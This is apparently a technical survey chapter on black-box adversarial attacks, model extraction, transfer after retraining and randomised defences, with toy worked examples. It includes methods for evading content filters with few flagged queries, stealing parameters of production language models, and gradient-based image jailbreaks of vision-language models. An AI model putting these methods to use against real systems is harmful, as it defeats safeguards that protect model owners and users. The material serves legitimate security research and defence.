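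Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues applied to evasion in 2018, spend far fewer queries on each step. The attacker draws n random directions u₁, …, uₙ, each of which changes every input value at once, and measures the slope along each:

g = (1/2nσ) Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

Here σ is the distance moved. Directions in which the loss rises steeply get a large positive weight, directions in which it falls get a negative one, and the weighted average points roughly along the gradient. In the two-unit network, the direction (1, 1) has a slope of −1 and contributes (−1, −1), while (1, −1) has a slope of 3 and contributes (3, −3). The average of these contributions is (1, −2), the exact gradient.

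With 3,072 inputs and only 25 directions, the estimate is poor. The cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient is typically about 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match. But it takes 50 queries instead of 6,144, and PGD can make progress with any direction that has some upward slope. In the example above, an attacker who tried only the first direction, (1, 1), would raise both inputs by 0.1. This is the wrong move for x₁, but it still lowers f from 0.2 to 0.1.

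Square Attack, the component of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, does not estimate slopes at all. For an L∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start with vertical stripes in which each colour value has moved up or down by the full ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and reset the changes inside it, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each colour channel.
3. Query the target, and keep the new square only if the scores have moved towards an error.
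4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on.

Each attempt uses one query. As in FGSM, using the full perturbation budget at every pixel is effective when the loss is close to linear. Square perturbations suit image classifiers because convolutional layers respond to patches of neighbouring pixels.

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and reported that random search of this kind tends to do best under a fixed L∞ budget, while gradient estimation is better at finding the smallest successful change. In one of the paper's experiments, Square Attack succeeded on every image with an average of 2,317 queries, less than half the number finite differences need to estimate a single gradient for a small image.

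### Attacks that see only the label

A label gives the attacker much less information. It stays the same under almost every small change to the input, so finite differences return zero, just as they would if the defender rounded the input. Labels are informative only at the decision boundary, so label-only attacks start by finding a point on that boundary.

Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, begins with an image that the target model assigns to a different class from the original image, such as a photograph of something else. It tries a random sideways step, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the result if the label still differs from the original's. Over thousands of queries, the image comes to look more like the original while remaining misclassified.

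HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), replaces most of this wandering with an estimate of the boundary's direction. Each round has three stages:

1. Binary search along the line between the original and the current adversarial example, to find where the label changes.
2. Query many small random changes around that point. Count each change as +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and average the changes with those signs. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the wrong class.
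3. Take a step in that direction and go back to the first stage.

Suppose the attacker of the two-unit network wants the class "−" and starts from (0.6, 0.6). Binary search towards the original (1.0, 0.4) finds the boundary at (0.9, 0.45), 0.112 from the original. If the random queries give the correct direction, (−1, 2), a short step leads to (0.88, 0.49). A second binary search finds the boundary at (0.92, 0.46), 0.100 from the original. The smallest possible distance is 0.089, so this round removed about half of the excess distance.

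Attacks still succeed less often when they have less information. For targeted attacks limited to 10,000 queries, Suya and colleagues found that the best label-only method succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with full scores succeeded almost every time. Many commercial interfaces return scores for only the top few classes, which should put an attacker somewhere between these two cases. They found only one published attack designed for this setting. They built a better one from Square Attack, but a label-only attack that ignored the scores beat it at most query limits.

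Query counts also ignore that some queries are riskier for the attacker than others. A spammer wants a message that the filter classifies as harmless, and each attempt that the filter flags may lead to throttling or a suspended account. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argued that flagged queries are the ones that matter, and that label-only attacks make a great many of them. HopSkipJump, for example, makes random changes around the decision boundary, and about half of them fall on the flagged side. Their redesigned attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but often many more queries in total. This helps against a filter that punishes suspicious content but not against one that only limits traffic.

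### Training a surrogate from queries

The attacks so far start again for every input. An attacker can instead spend the queries once, on training a surrogate, and then run white-box attacks on it and count on transfer. Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to do this with only labels and a small initial dataset:

1. Collect a small set of inputs of the right kind, such as handwritten digits, and ask the target to label them.
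2. Train a surrogate on those labels.
3. For each input, use the surrogate's gradient to take a step in the direction that most changes its score for the assigned label. Add the new point to the set, which doubles its size.
4. Ask the target to label the new points, retrain the surrogate, and repeat for a few rounds.
5. Attack the surrogate with FGSM or a similar method, and submit the results to the target.

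The third step reduces the number of queries needed by choosing inputs where the surrogate's output changes fastest, since these are most likely to reveal mistakes about the target's boundary. The group attacked a digit classifier they had trained through MetaMind's online service, which hid the model from them. After 6,400 queries, the target misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, although the surrogates in those tests were simple logistic regressions.

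Digits are an easy case for this kind of surrogate extraction. Suya and colleagues note that it fails on complex image classification, and that a recent method that generates its own queries needs at least 4 million of them for a model trained on CIFAR-10. Attackers of image classifiers usually start from a surrogate that someone else has trained on similar data, and rely on weaknesses that separately trained networks share.

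Combining surrogates with queries works better than using either alone. Suya's group compared three attacks, with the same four surrogates available to each. Square Attack, which doesn't use surrogates, needed 2,317 queries. A published attack that used the surrogates to choose promising directions needed 1,242 and succeeded on 97.7% of images. The group then tried a simple combination. They attacked the surrogates first, submitted the results, and ran Square Attack only on the images that had failed to transfer. This succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries.

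The published attack had looked like an advance because it was compared with Square Attack, whose threat model does not include surrogates. Suya's group found this fault to be common in black-box research. Papers make different assumptions about feedback, data and pretrained models, often without stating them, and then compare their results directly. The surveyed attacks also left out some plausible attackers, such as those with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's training set. Most real attackers could probably collect data of this kind.

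Running time can distort comparisons too. Papers on transfer usually stop every attack after the same number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks. When Suya and colleagues gave each attack 30 minutes per batch, the success rate of one targeted method rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. The attacks had fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising long afterwards. But against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps and then fell, even as the loss on the surrogate kept increasing. An attacker who gets no feedback from the target therefore can't reliably tell when to stop.

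### Recovering the parameters themselves

A surrogate only approximates the target, but for some networks, queries can recover the actual parameters, which gives the attacker white-box access. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats this recovery as code-breaking, with the weights as the secret key and the queries as chosen messages.

The method exploits the fact that a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, with kinks where a hidden unit switches on or off. The two-unit network, f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), shows how an attacker can use a kink to recover a unit's weights. Suppose the attacker holds x₂ at 1.0 and varies x₁ from 0 to 1. The slope of f is −1 at one end and +1 at the other, so there must be a kink in between, and a binary search finds it at x₁ = 0.5. The attacker then uses finite differences to estimate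 the gradient on each side, which is (−1, −1) on the left and (1, −2) on the right. The second unit is active on both sides, so its contribution cancels when the attacker subtracts the left gradient from the right. The difference, (2, −1), is the first unit's pair of weights.

In general, the difference is the unit's incoming weights multiplied by an unknown constant that depends on the rest of the network. Its size doesn't matter, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. The attacker needs more queries to find the constant's sign, which determines the side of the kink on which the unit is active. The attacker can compute the bias from the position of the kink, where the unit's input is zero.

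After recovering one layer, the attacker can compute its outputs and attack the next layer in the same way. In deeper layers, any given input switches off about half of the units in the previous layer, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to find several kinks of the same unit and merge the partial results. Errors also grow with depth. In Carlini and colleagues' attack, an error of about one part in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which could make the third unrecoverable. They solved this with a refinement step that doubles the number of correct digits before the attack moves to the next layer.

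"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" reports extracting a digit classifier of about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, with about 3 million queries, or 30 per parameter. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 3 parts in 100 million. For a deeper network of 4,020 parameters, about 370,000 queries brought the largest error below one part in a trillion. A copy's parameters can differ from the original's in scale and in the order of the hidden units, but neither difference affects the output.

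The attack assumed a known architecture, freely chosen inputs, full numerical outputs, 64-bit arithmetic and ReLU units. Finding the signs could also take time that grew exponentially with the number of units. Later work has removed some of these limits:

- *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced the exponential step and applied the new method to a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. The new step took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.
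- *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) worked from labels alone on networks of up to 100,000 parameters. A later attack claimed to do this in polynomial time, a claim that *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions.
- *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) takes on the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture.

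Defenders have also responded, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports an attack that defeats one of the proposed defences. The kind of network people deploy is the larger obstacle for attackers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that the polynomial-time attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple ReLU networks, so they do not apply to the larger convolutional models it studies, which compute in 16 bits. At that precision, rounding erases the tiny differences between neighbouring queries.

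Fully extracting a production language model is far beyond what attackers can do, but they can recover part of one. The last layer multiplies a hidden vector of h numbers by a large matrix to produce a logit for every item in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 items, but every list of logits is a combination of the same h columns. An attacker who collects more than h such lists can therefore work out h by counting how many are linearly independent, and recover the matrix itself up to an unknown h × h transformation. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to two of OpenAI's older models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same matrix from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The matrix alone is not enough for a gradient attack,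 because the attacker still lacks every layer before it.

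## When the target has been retrained

Retraining a model changes its parameters, but adversarial examples computed on the old version often fool the new one. Developers retrain for reasons such as new data or a better architecture, and sometimes to make an attacker's copy out of date. In each case, an attacker who has only the old parameters is using a surrogate for the defender's current model, so the attack depends on transfer.

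### Why an adversarial example can outlive its parameters

Close to the original input, a model's score is roughly linear, so its gradient predicts the effect of any small change. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the target's score and takes a sign step of size ε computed on the surrogate. The target's score falls by about

ε × [ sign(g_surrogate) · g_target ],

where each g is a model's gradient with respect to the input, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The attack succeeds if this fall is larger than the score the target started with. The condition involves the models' gradients but does not compare their parameters, and the surrogate contributes only the signs of its gradient. Two networks with entirely different weights can therefore share adversarial examples.

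An attacker with the target's own gradient would get every sign right, and the fall would be ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Wrong signs from a surrogate subtract from that. If the surrogate gives the right sign for entries that make up 60% of the sum and the wrong sign for the other 40%, the attacker gets 20% of the white-box effect.

In the two-unit network, suppose retraining changes the first unit's weight on x₂ from −1 to −0.5:

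f′(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

At (1.0, 0.4) the score is now 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the gradient is (1, −1.5) instead of (1, −2). The signs of the old gradient are (1, −1), so by the formula a step of 0.1 should lower the new score by 0.1 × (1 + 1.5) = 0.25. The old adversarial example, (0.9, 0.5), scores 0.15 on the new model, which still labels it "+". A step of 0.2 in the same direction lowers the score to −0.1 and flips the label.

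The smaller step failed even though the surrogate's gradient had the same signs as the target's. An attacker with the new parameters would have taken the same step and failed too, because retraining had moved the decision boundary further from this input. A failed transfer can therefore mean either that the surrogate's gradient gave the wrong direction or that the target is more robust at that input. Only a white-box attack on the target can distinguish the two.

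Real image classifiers agree far less than these two networks do. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The gradients of different models were almost at right angles, yet most untargeted adversarial examples transferred. Even slight alignment matters a great deal in an image with 150,000 input values, where a random pattern of signs would typically achieve about 0.3% of the white-box effect. A surrogate that achieves 5% is therefore many times better than chance. Liu and colleagues also plotted the models' decision boundaries around one image and found that they lined up closely, so a step long enough to leave the correct region of one model would usually leave the others' as well.

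### Gradient alignment and the choice of surrogate

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked out the same approximation for an L2 budget. The attacker moves a distance ε along the surrogate's loss gradient, and the target's loss rises by about

ε × ‖g_target‖₂ × cos φ,

where the gradients are now those of the loss and φ is the angle between them. For a white-box attacker φ is zero and the cosine is 1. The length of the target's gradient therefore limits the damage a small step can do. The cosine, which they call gradient alignment, is the share of that damage the surrogate delivers. In the two-unit example it is 0.99.

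This describes one small step, but a longer attack may also climb to a peak in the surrogate's loss that exists only because of the particular examples the surrogate was trained on. To measure this risk, Demontis and colleagues trained each type of surrogate on ten different training sets and recorded how much the loss at the same input varied from one training set to another.

The experiments tested these ideas on several types of classifier, including support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. The task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The target and the surrogate were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images each, and the attacker made no queries. Each type had a complex version and a simpler one with stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

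Within each type, simpler targets had smaller input gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. Attacks from simpler surrogates also transferred better, because the surrogates' losses varied less from one training set to another. Even attacks from surrogates trained on a fifth as much data caused similar error rates. The results on Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app, were mostly similar.

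The attacks even transferred to random forests, which are made of decision trees and have no gradient. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had changed that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on the malware data, because the attacker could change only a few features and was unlikely to affect every tree.

An attacker can't compute the alignment without the target's gradient, so the advice is to choose a simple, strongly regularised surrogate. Its adversarial examples need larger changes than those from a complex surrogate, however, because the complex one has more irregularities close to the original input. These results come from small classifiers on two-class problems, but work on deep networks is consistent with them. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that a simple attack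 on a better surrogate transfers more reliably than a sophisticated attack on a worse one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that robust models make better surrogates. If so, a developer who publishes a robust model also gives attackers a useful surrogate.

### How much survives retraining

In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) give the clearest comparison of different kinds of target. They computed untargeted adversarial examples on one ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, using an L∞ budget of 4/255 and 50 steps. They then tested these examples on eight other ImageNet models, all of which had classified the original images correctly.

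A separately trained ResNet-50 misclassified 45.3% of the adversarial examples. Three variants of the same design, one deeper and two wider, misclassified between 28.8% and 31.5%. Among models from other families, the rate was about 17% for DenseNet-201 and VGG19 and 5.3% for Inception v3. For this basic attack, retraining the same architecture stopped more than half of the adversarial examples, and switching to an unrelated architecture stopped most of the rest.

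New training data seem to offer less protection than a new architecture. In the digit experiments, attacks transferred between models that shared no training images. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, retrained models from scratch and gave each version some different data to make the versions differ. Targeted attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on the versions the attacker had and 86.6% of the time on the next version.

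That is nearly twice the ResNet-50 figure, although targeted attacks are normally harder to transfer. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Shan and colleagues averaged over four tasks and three attacks, and all versions of a model shared the same architecture and training settings. In the ResNet-50 test, the surrogates and the target came from different sources.

The perturbation budget matters at least as much. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, images computed on a single model fooled the other four between 61% and 95% of the time, even across architectures. But the attack typically changed each colour value by about 23 steps on the 0-to-255 scale (as a root mean square), while a budget of 4/255 allows at most 4. At this size, a shared architecture gave no clear advantage. Images computed on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than images computed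 on two deeper ResNets did. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest between attackers and defenders, gives transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%.

### Attacking many possible targets at once

An attacker who expects retraining can treat the new parameters as an unknown draw from all those that training might have produced. The aim is then a perturbation that works on most of them:

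maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε the average over θ of L(f(x + δ, θ), y).

The simplest approximation is to average over an ensemble of surrogates. Suppose the attacker of the retrained two-unit network has a surrogate with gradient (1, 0.5), whose second sign is wrong. A step of 0.1 against this gradient leads to (0.9, 0.3) and raises the target's score from 0.4 to 0.45. Averaging this gradient with that of the original network, (1, −2), gives (1, −0.75), which has the right signs. In general, errors peculiar to one surrogate tend to cancel, while the directions that the surrogates share, and that the target probably shares too, remain.

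Liu and colleagues introduced this method for targeted attacks. If Jᵢ is the probability that surrogate i gives to the attacker's chosen class, the attack minimises

−log( Σᵢ αᵢ Jᵢ(x′) ) + λ · d(x, x′),

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1 and d measures the size of the change. The researchers gave every surrogate the same weight and set λ to zero, relying on the optimiser to stay close to the original image. They attacked four of their five models at a time and tested the results on the fifth.

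With a single surrogate, at most 4% of targeted images made another model predict the chosen label. With four surrogates, the success rate on the fifth model was between 11% for GoogLeNet and 46% for ResNet-50, but the changes to the images were somewhat larger. Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time, with smaller changes than the single-surrogate attacks had used.

The group also submitted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. About 18% of the targeted images made with an ensemble received labels close to the chosen one, compared with 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone. They judged by eye which labels were close enough, because Clarifai used a different set of labels.

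Larger ensembles transfer better but take more computation. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this trade-off by changing the surrogates between steps. Choosing 4 of 20 available models at each step raised transfer by 8.5% over existing attacks that use the same amount of computation. An attacker who can make a few queries can also adjust the weights αᵢ to suit the target. According to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), this takes about three queries on average for a targeted attack with 20 surrogates. Adjusting the weights would suit an attacker whose target has just changed, since the surrogates can stay the same.

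Mixing surrogate types may also help. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) combined four ordinary models with two adversarially trained ones and tested the resulting attacks on 31 other models. Its improved ensemble attacks showed the largest gains against adversarially trained targets.

Other methods help attacks computed on a single surrogate transfer to the target. Momentum adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to the current one, so that the attack follows directions that persist over many steps. Input diversity changes the image randomly before computing each gradient. Gubri and colleagues resized the image at half of the steps, to no less than 90% of its original size. A perturbation that still works after such changes is less likely to depend on the details of one model.

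Gubri and colleagues proposed a third method, which samples many parameter settings near one trained model. They called it LGV, for large geometric vicinity:

1. Start from an ordinary trained network.
2. Continue training for 5 to 10 passes through the data, with a learning rate high enough to keep the parameters moving around instead of settling.
3. Save the parameters four times per pass, which gives 40 versions after ten passes.
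4. At each attack step, compute the gradient on a different saved version.

Each step still needs only one gradient, so the attack costs no more to run than an attack on one model. The extra training is also cheap, since the original network had needed 130 passes. The saved versions are somewhat less accurate than the original, about 71% compared with 76%, but this doesn't matter to the attacker. The percentages of adversarial examples that fooled each target were:

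| Target | One ResNet-50 | With momentum | With input diversity | With both | LGV | LGV with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | 45.3 | 53.0 | 75.0 | 81.2 | 95.4 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6 | 36.3 | 56.4 | 63.8 | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5 | 22.0 | 41.6 | 49.3 | 69.3 | 82.3 |
| VGG19 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 39.7 | 46.7 | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| Inception v1 | 10.4 | 13.9 | 27.7 | 33.0 | 58.1 | 78.6 |
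| Inception v3 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 15.2 | 19.4 | 25.3 | 45.4 |

Retraining the same architecture gives almost no protection against this attacker. Changing the architecture still helps somewhat, since more than half of the attacks still fail against Inception v3. LGV also requires suitable training data. Anyone can obtain ImageNet, but an attacker who has stolen a private model may have only a small part of its training data.

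The shape of the loss probably explains this. An ordinary network's loss has narrow peaks, and PGD climbs one of them. The target's peaks are in slightly different places, so an input at the top of a narrow peak on the surrogate may be well down the slope on the target. If the peak is broad, the same shift lowers the loss less. Gubri and colleagues found that averaging the saved parameters gave a network with a much flatter loss than the original, and that adversarial examples from it also lay on broader peaks.

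Flatness alone can't explain how well a surrogate transfers, because a single saved version is a weaker surrogate than the full set despite being flatter than the original. The directions in which the versions differ also matter. The group took these differences from one network, halved them and added them to a network from a separate training run. The result transferred 10 percentage points better on average than the second network with random noise added to its weights. Separate training runs therefore seem to vary in partly similar ways, which an attacker can learn from one run and use against another.

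*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) lists LGV alongside Bayesian attacks, which estimate a probability distribution over a surrogate's weights and sample from it. In both approaches, the attacker uses many guesses about the parameters instead of one.

### Transfer between vision-language models

Transfer is much less reliable when the attacker wants a vision-language model to write something specific. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests. They used gradients to find a single image that would make a model give useful answers to many harmful prompts, and tried this on more than 40 open models.

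The attack always worked on the model whose gradients it used, in fewer than 500 steps. The resulting images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or language model with the attacked model. An image computed on an ensemble of eight models worked on all eight but on no model outside the ensemble.

The researchers then looked for models similar enough for the attack to transfer. They started with models that had begun training from identical parameters, and used another AI model, Claude 3 Opus, to score how harmful and helpful the answers were. The image raised the score of the model under attack to about 87.5%. On three sibling models trained on additional data, it raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. It had no effect on a sibling that had gone through an extra training stage, in which the developer trains only the connector, a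 small network that passes the encoder's output to the language model. The connector therefore seems to matter a great deal for this kind of attack.

Related experiments suggest what happens when a developer fine-tunes a private model from a public checkpoint (openly released parameters). Schaeffer and colleagues computed an adversarial image on a model after one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of the same model. The effect was strongest after another quarter or half pass and then faded. After two more passes, the score was about 40%, compared with roughly 30% without an attack. Further training can remove most of the effect, at least when the attacker uses only one earlier version. Lighter fine-tuning would probably leave more of it.

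Ensembles did work when their members were closely related to the target. With eight such models, the attack scored close to the maximum on every target except the one with the extra training stage. An attacker who has the public checkpoint could produce such models by fine-tuning it several times on plausible data, but would have to guess how the developer trained the private model.

These results do not necessarily conflict with reports of successful attacks on closed systems, because the tasks are different. Yang and colleagues, for example, report that their changing ensemble also transfers better to commercial vision services and large vision-language models. An attack on image recognition only has to make the model misidentify what is in a picture. A universal jailbreak has to produce particular kinds of text in response to many prompts, which depends on the encoder, the connector and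 the language model together.

The freedom to change the image may also have made the attack less likely to transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues let the attack set every value of a 512 × 512 colour image. They suggest that this gives the optimiser so many solutions that it can find one that works on all eight models without relying on anything the models have in common. A text attack that changes 20 tokens has far fewer options, and researchers had reported that jailbreaks of this kind transfer, though others disputed how well.

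The group did not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and their models are from 2024 or earlier. Their results are good evidence that ordinary gradient attacks do not automatically transfer between vision-language models, but weak evidence that a closed model is safe from an attacker with better methods or a more modest goal.

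### Retraining as a defence

If retraining can break an attack, a defender might retrain on purpose. Defences that keep changing the model are called moving-target defences. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) describes a defence that generates a pool of models from a single base model and selects one of them to answer each query. It later replaces the whole pool with another prepared in advance. The design is meant to keep accuracy close to the base model's while making the models different enough that adversarial examples do not transfer between them.

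How much this protects depends on whether the attacker knows about the rotation. *Morphence-2.0* aims at robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks, but either kind of attacker may or may not know about it. An attacker who computes gradients on one fixed model and submits the results to the pool is only testing ordinary transfer. An attacker who knows how the defence works could generate a similar pool and attack its average. The success of LGV suggests this could work, since sampling around one network was enough to fool another with no common ancestor. Models derived from the same base would normally be more alike than those two networks, unless the defender had trained them specifically to differ.

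MTDeep, an earlier moving-target design, randomly selects a network from a fixed set for each input. It assumes the attacker knows the selection probabilities but not which network is selected, so it belongs with randomised models more than with retrained ones.

Shan and colleagues addressed a more specific problem, which is how to keep a service running after someone steals its model. Their system, Neo, does not rely on retraining alone, since 86.6% of attacks would still succeed. It also looks for signs that an input came from an attack on a stolen version:

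1. After each leak, the developer trains a new version from scratch on the usual data plus some unrelated images. For example, the developer might add pictures of stop signs to one class of an object classifier. Each version gets different additions, so its loss has a different shape away from normal inputs.
2. The system runs each incoming input through the new version and every leaked one.
3. It compares the losses for the class c that the new version predicts:

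Δ(x) = max over leaked versions j of [ L(F_new(x), c) − L(F_j(x), c) ].

4. If Δ is above a threshold, the system rejects the input. The developer sets the threshold from normal inputs, according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

An attacker pushes the loss very low on the stolen model but not as low on the new one, and the filter uses this difference. In the two-unit network, the step of 0.2 that fools both versions gives the input (0.8, 0.6). The stolen version scores this input at −0.4 and the new version at −0.1, so the stolen version is more confident of the wrong label. At the original input, the new version is more confident, with a score of 0.4 compared with 0.2 for the stolen version. Using a standard loss, log(1 + e^−|score|), Δ (the new version's loss minus the stolen version's) is about 0.13 for the adversarial example and −0.09 for the original.

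Shan and colleagues proved a simple version of this result for a squared loss. The proof assumes that near the adversarial example the two models have the same slope but differ by a constant D, and that the attacker has reduced the loss on the stolen model to below γ. If the attack still transfers, in the simplest case the loss on the new model is higher by at least D(D − 2√γ). An attacker can shrink this gap to avoid the filter by stopping early and leaving γ larger, but the resulting adversarial example is less confident and less likely to fool the new model.

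After each leak, the attacker in these tests had all the stolen models and their filters, a tenth of the training data and limited query access to the new version. Only the new version itself was secret. Neo withstood between 7 and 10 successive leaks, while existing methods for training models that share few adversarial examples withstood less than one on average. Seven adaptive attacks typically reduced the number of leaks Neo could withstand by less than one.

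In those figures, a recovery counts as successful if no more than 20% of attacks get through, so an attacker who can make several attempts may still succeed. The developer also has to notice the leak, because the attacker has ordinary white-box access until the new version is in place. Shan and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not easily obtain a similar model elsewhere, which is reasonable for a proprietary medical classifier but not for a model fine-tuned from a public checkpoint. The filter compares inputs only with the versions the developer knows have leaked, so it might miss an attack computed on another similar model.

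*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that an update can raise a model's average robustness while making some previously robust inputs vulnerable. Suppose a model resists attack on 500 of 1,000 test images before an update and on 550 afterwards. It may have become robust on 100 images and vulnerable on 50 others, but the average would show only the net gain.

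The two-unit network has this problem too. Retraining protected (1.0, 0.4) from a step of 0.1 by raising the score, which also brings inputs of class "−" closer to the boundary. The old score at (0.6, 0.5) is −0.4. A step of 0.1 to (0.7, 0.4) raises it to −0.1, so the attack fails. The retrained network gives the same altered input a score of 0.1 and classifies it as "+". An attacker who had saved the failed input could resubmit it after the update and succeed, without knowing the new parameters or even that the model had changed.

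The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the updated model with adversarial training while constraining it to stay robust on the adversarial examples that the old version classified correctly. In tests on robust image classifiers, this reduced regressions more than competing methods did. Unlike Morphence and Neo, the method does not depend on hiding a change of model from the attacker. It addresses regressions caused by updates that developers would make anyway, and a developer who retrains often as a defence would face them with each update.

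## Attacking a model that is randomised at each query

A randomised model changes its computation at every query, not just when it is retrained. We can write such a model as f(x, θ, ω), where ω is the random draw. A white-box attacker also knows the distribution of ω but can't know which value the model will draw for the final input, so the attack has to work on draws that have not happened yet.

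### Where the randomness enters

Defenders have put the random draw at almost every point between the input and the output:

- *The input.* Random resizing and padding, one of the defences that *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) reviews, changes an image's size and position before the classifier sees it. BaRT, from 2019, applies a random series of blurs, noise patterns and colour shifts.
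- *The activations.* Some defences add noise to the outputs of hidden layers or drop some of those outputs at random.
- *The weights.* Others add noise to the parameters or sample them afresh for each query.
- *The choice of model.* A randomised ensemble keeps several models and picks one for each query, so a query costs no more than it would with a single model.
- *The scores.* The defender adds noise to the logits or rescales them before returning an answer.
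- *Diffusion purification.* The defender adds noise to the input and then removes it with a generative model.

Where a defence applies its randomness affects how much accuracy it loses on ordinary images. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) separates defences that change the input before the model runs from those that change the scores afterwards. Changing the input can change the label of an ordinary image. Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *MOAT*, combined random resizing with a median filter and JPEG compression to protect vision transformers from attacks that increase the computation they use. The larger model's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.5% to 76.5%. Changing only the scores can leave every label as it was, but doesn't always do so. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, found that random noise on the logits lowered an ImageNet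 classifier's accuracy by 2.2 percentage points because it sometimes changed which class came first.

Randomising the scores does nothing against a white-box attacker, who can compute gradients on the model without the noise. It can only hinder attackers who depend on queries.

### Following the average gradient

The standard attack on a randomised model is expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed it to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints, where the random draw was the position of the camera and the lighting. The attacker looks for a perturbation that works on average:

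maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε the average over ω of L(f(x + δ, θ, ω), y).

An attacker facing a model that is randomised at each query can sample from the defender's actual distribution. An attacker who expects retraining has a similar objective, but has to guess what the new parameters might be.

To use PGD, the attacker needs the gradient of this average. If ω can take a finite number of values ωᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, then

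∇x Σ pᵢ L(f(x, θ, ωᵢ), y) = Σ pᵢ ∇x L(f(x, θ, ωᵢ), y),

because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The gradient of the expected loss is therefore the expected gradient. The same holds for continuous draws under mild smoothness conditions, provided that the input does not affect the odds. If it does, as when a model is more likely to drop weak activations than strong ones, the exact gradient has an extra term for the change in those odds.

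The attacker can seldom compute the whole sum, and so estimates it from k independent draws:

g = (1/k) Σ ∇x L(f(x, θ, ωⱼ), y).

This estimate is right on average. If an entry of the gradient has standard deviation σ across draws, the same entry of g has standard deviation σ/√k, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

An L∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which is easier to estimate than its size. Suppose an entry's standard deviation is five times its mean and the noise is Gaussian. A single draw then gives the right sign 58% of the time, the average of 25 draws 84%, and the average of 100 draws 98%.

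In PGD, this average replaces the single gradient. At each step, the attacker makes k fresh random draws, computes the input gradient for each, and moves the input in the direction of the sign of their average. After the last step, the attacker tests the result on new draws.

An attack with N steps and k random draws per step needs N × k forward and backward passes. A 40-step attack needs 200 passes with five draws per step and 800 with 20.

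The final test of an attack also needs enough draws. *Stochastic Security* (2020) treats the classifier under attack as the model's average output, F(x), which is deterministic even though each answer is random. Attackers at the time typically used 10 to 30 draws. The paper argues that they should use enough to estimate F(x) accurately before declaring success, because otherwise one unlucky answer could count as a successful attack. But if the real system answers from a single draw, the share of draws that give a wrong label matters more than the average, especially when the attacker can try repeatedly.

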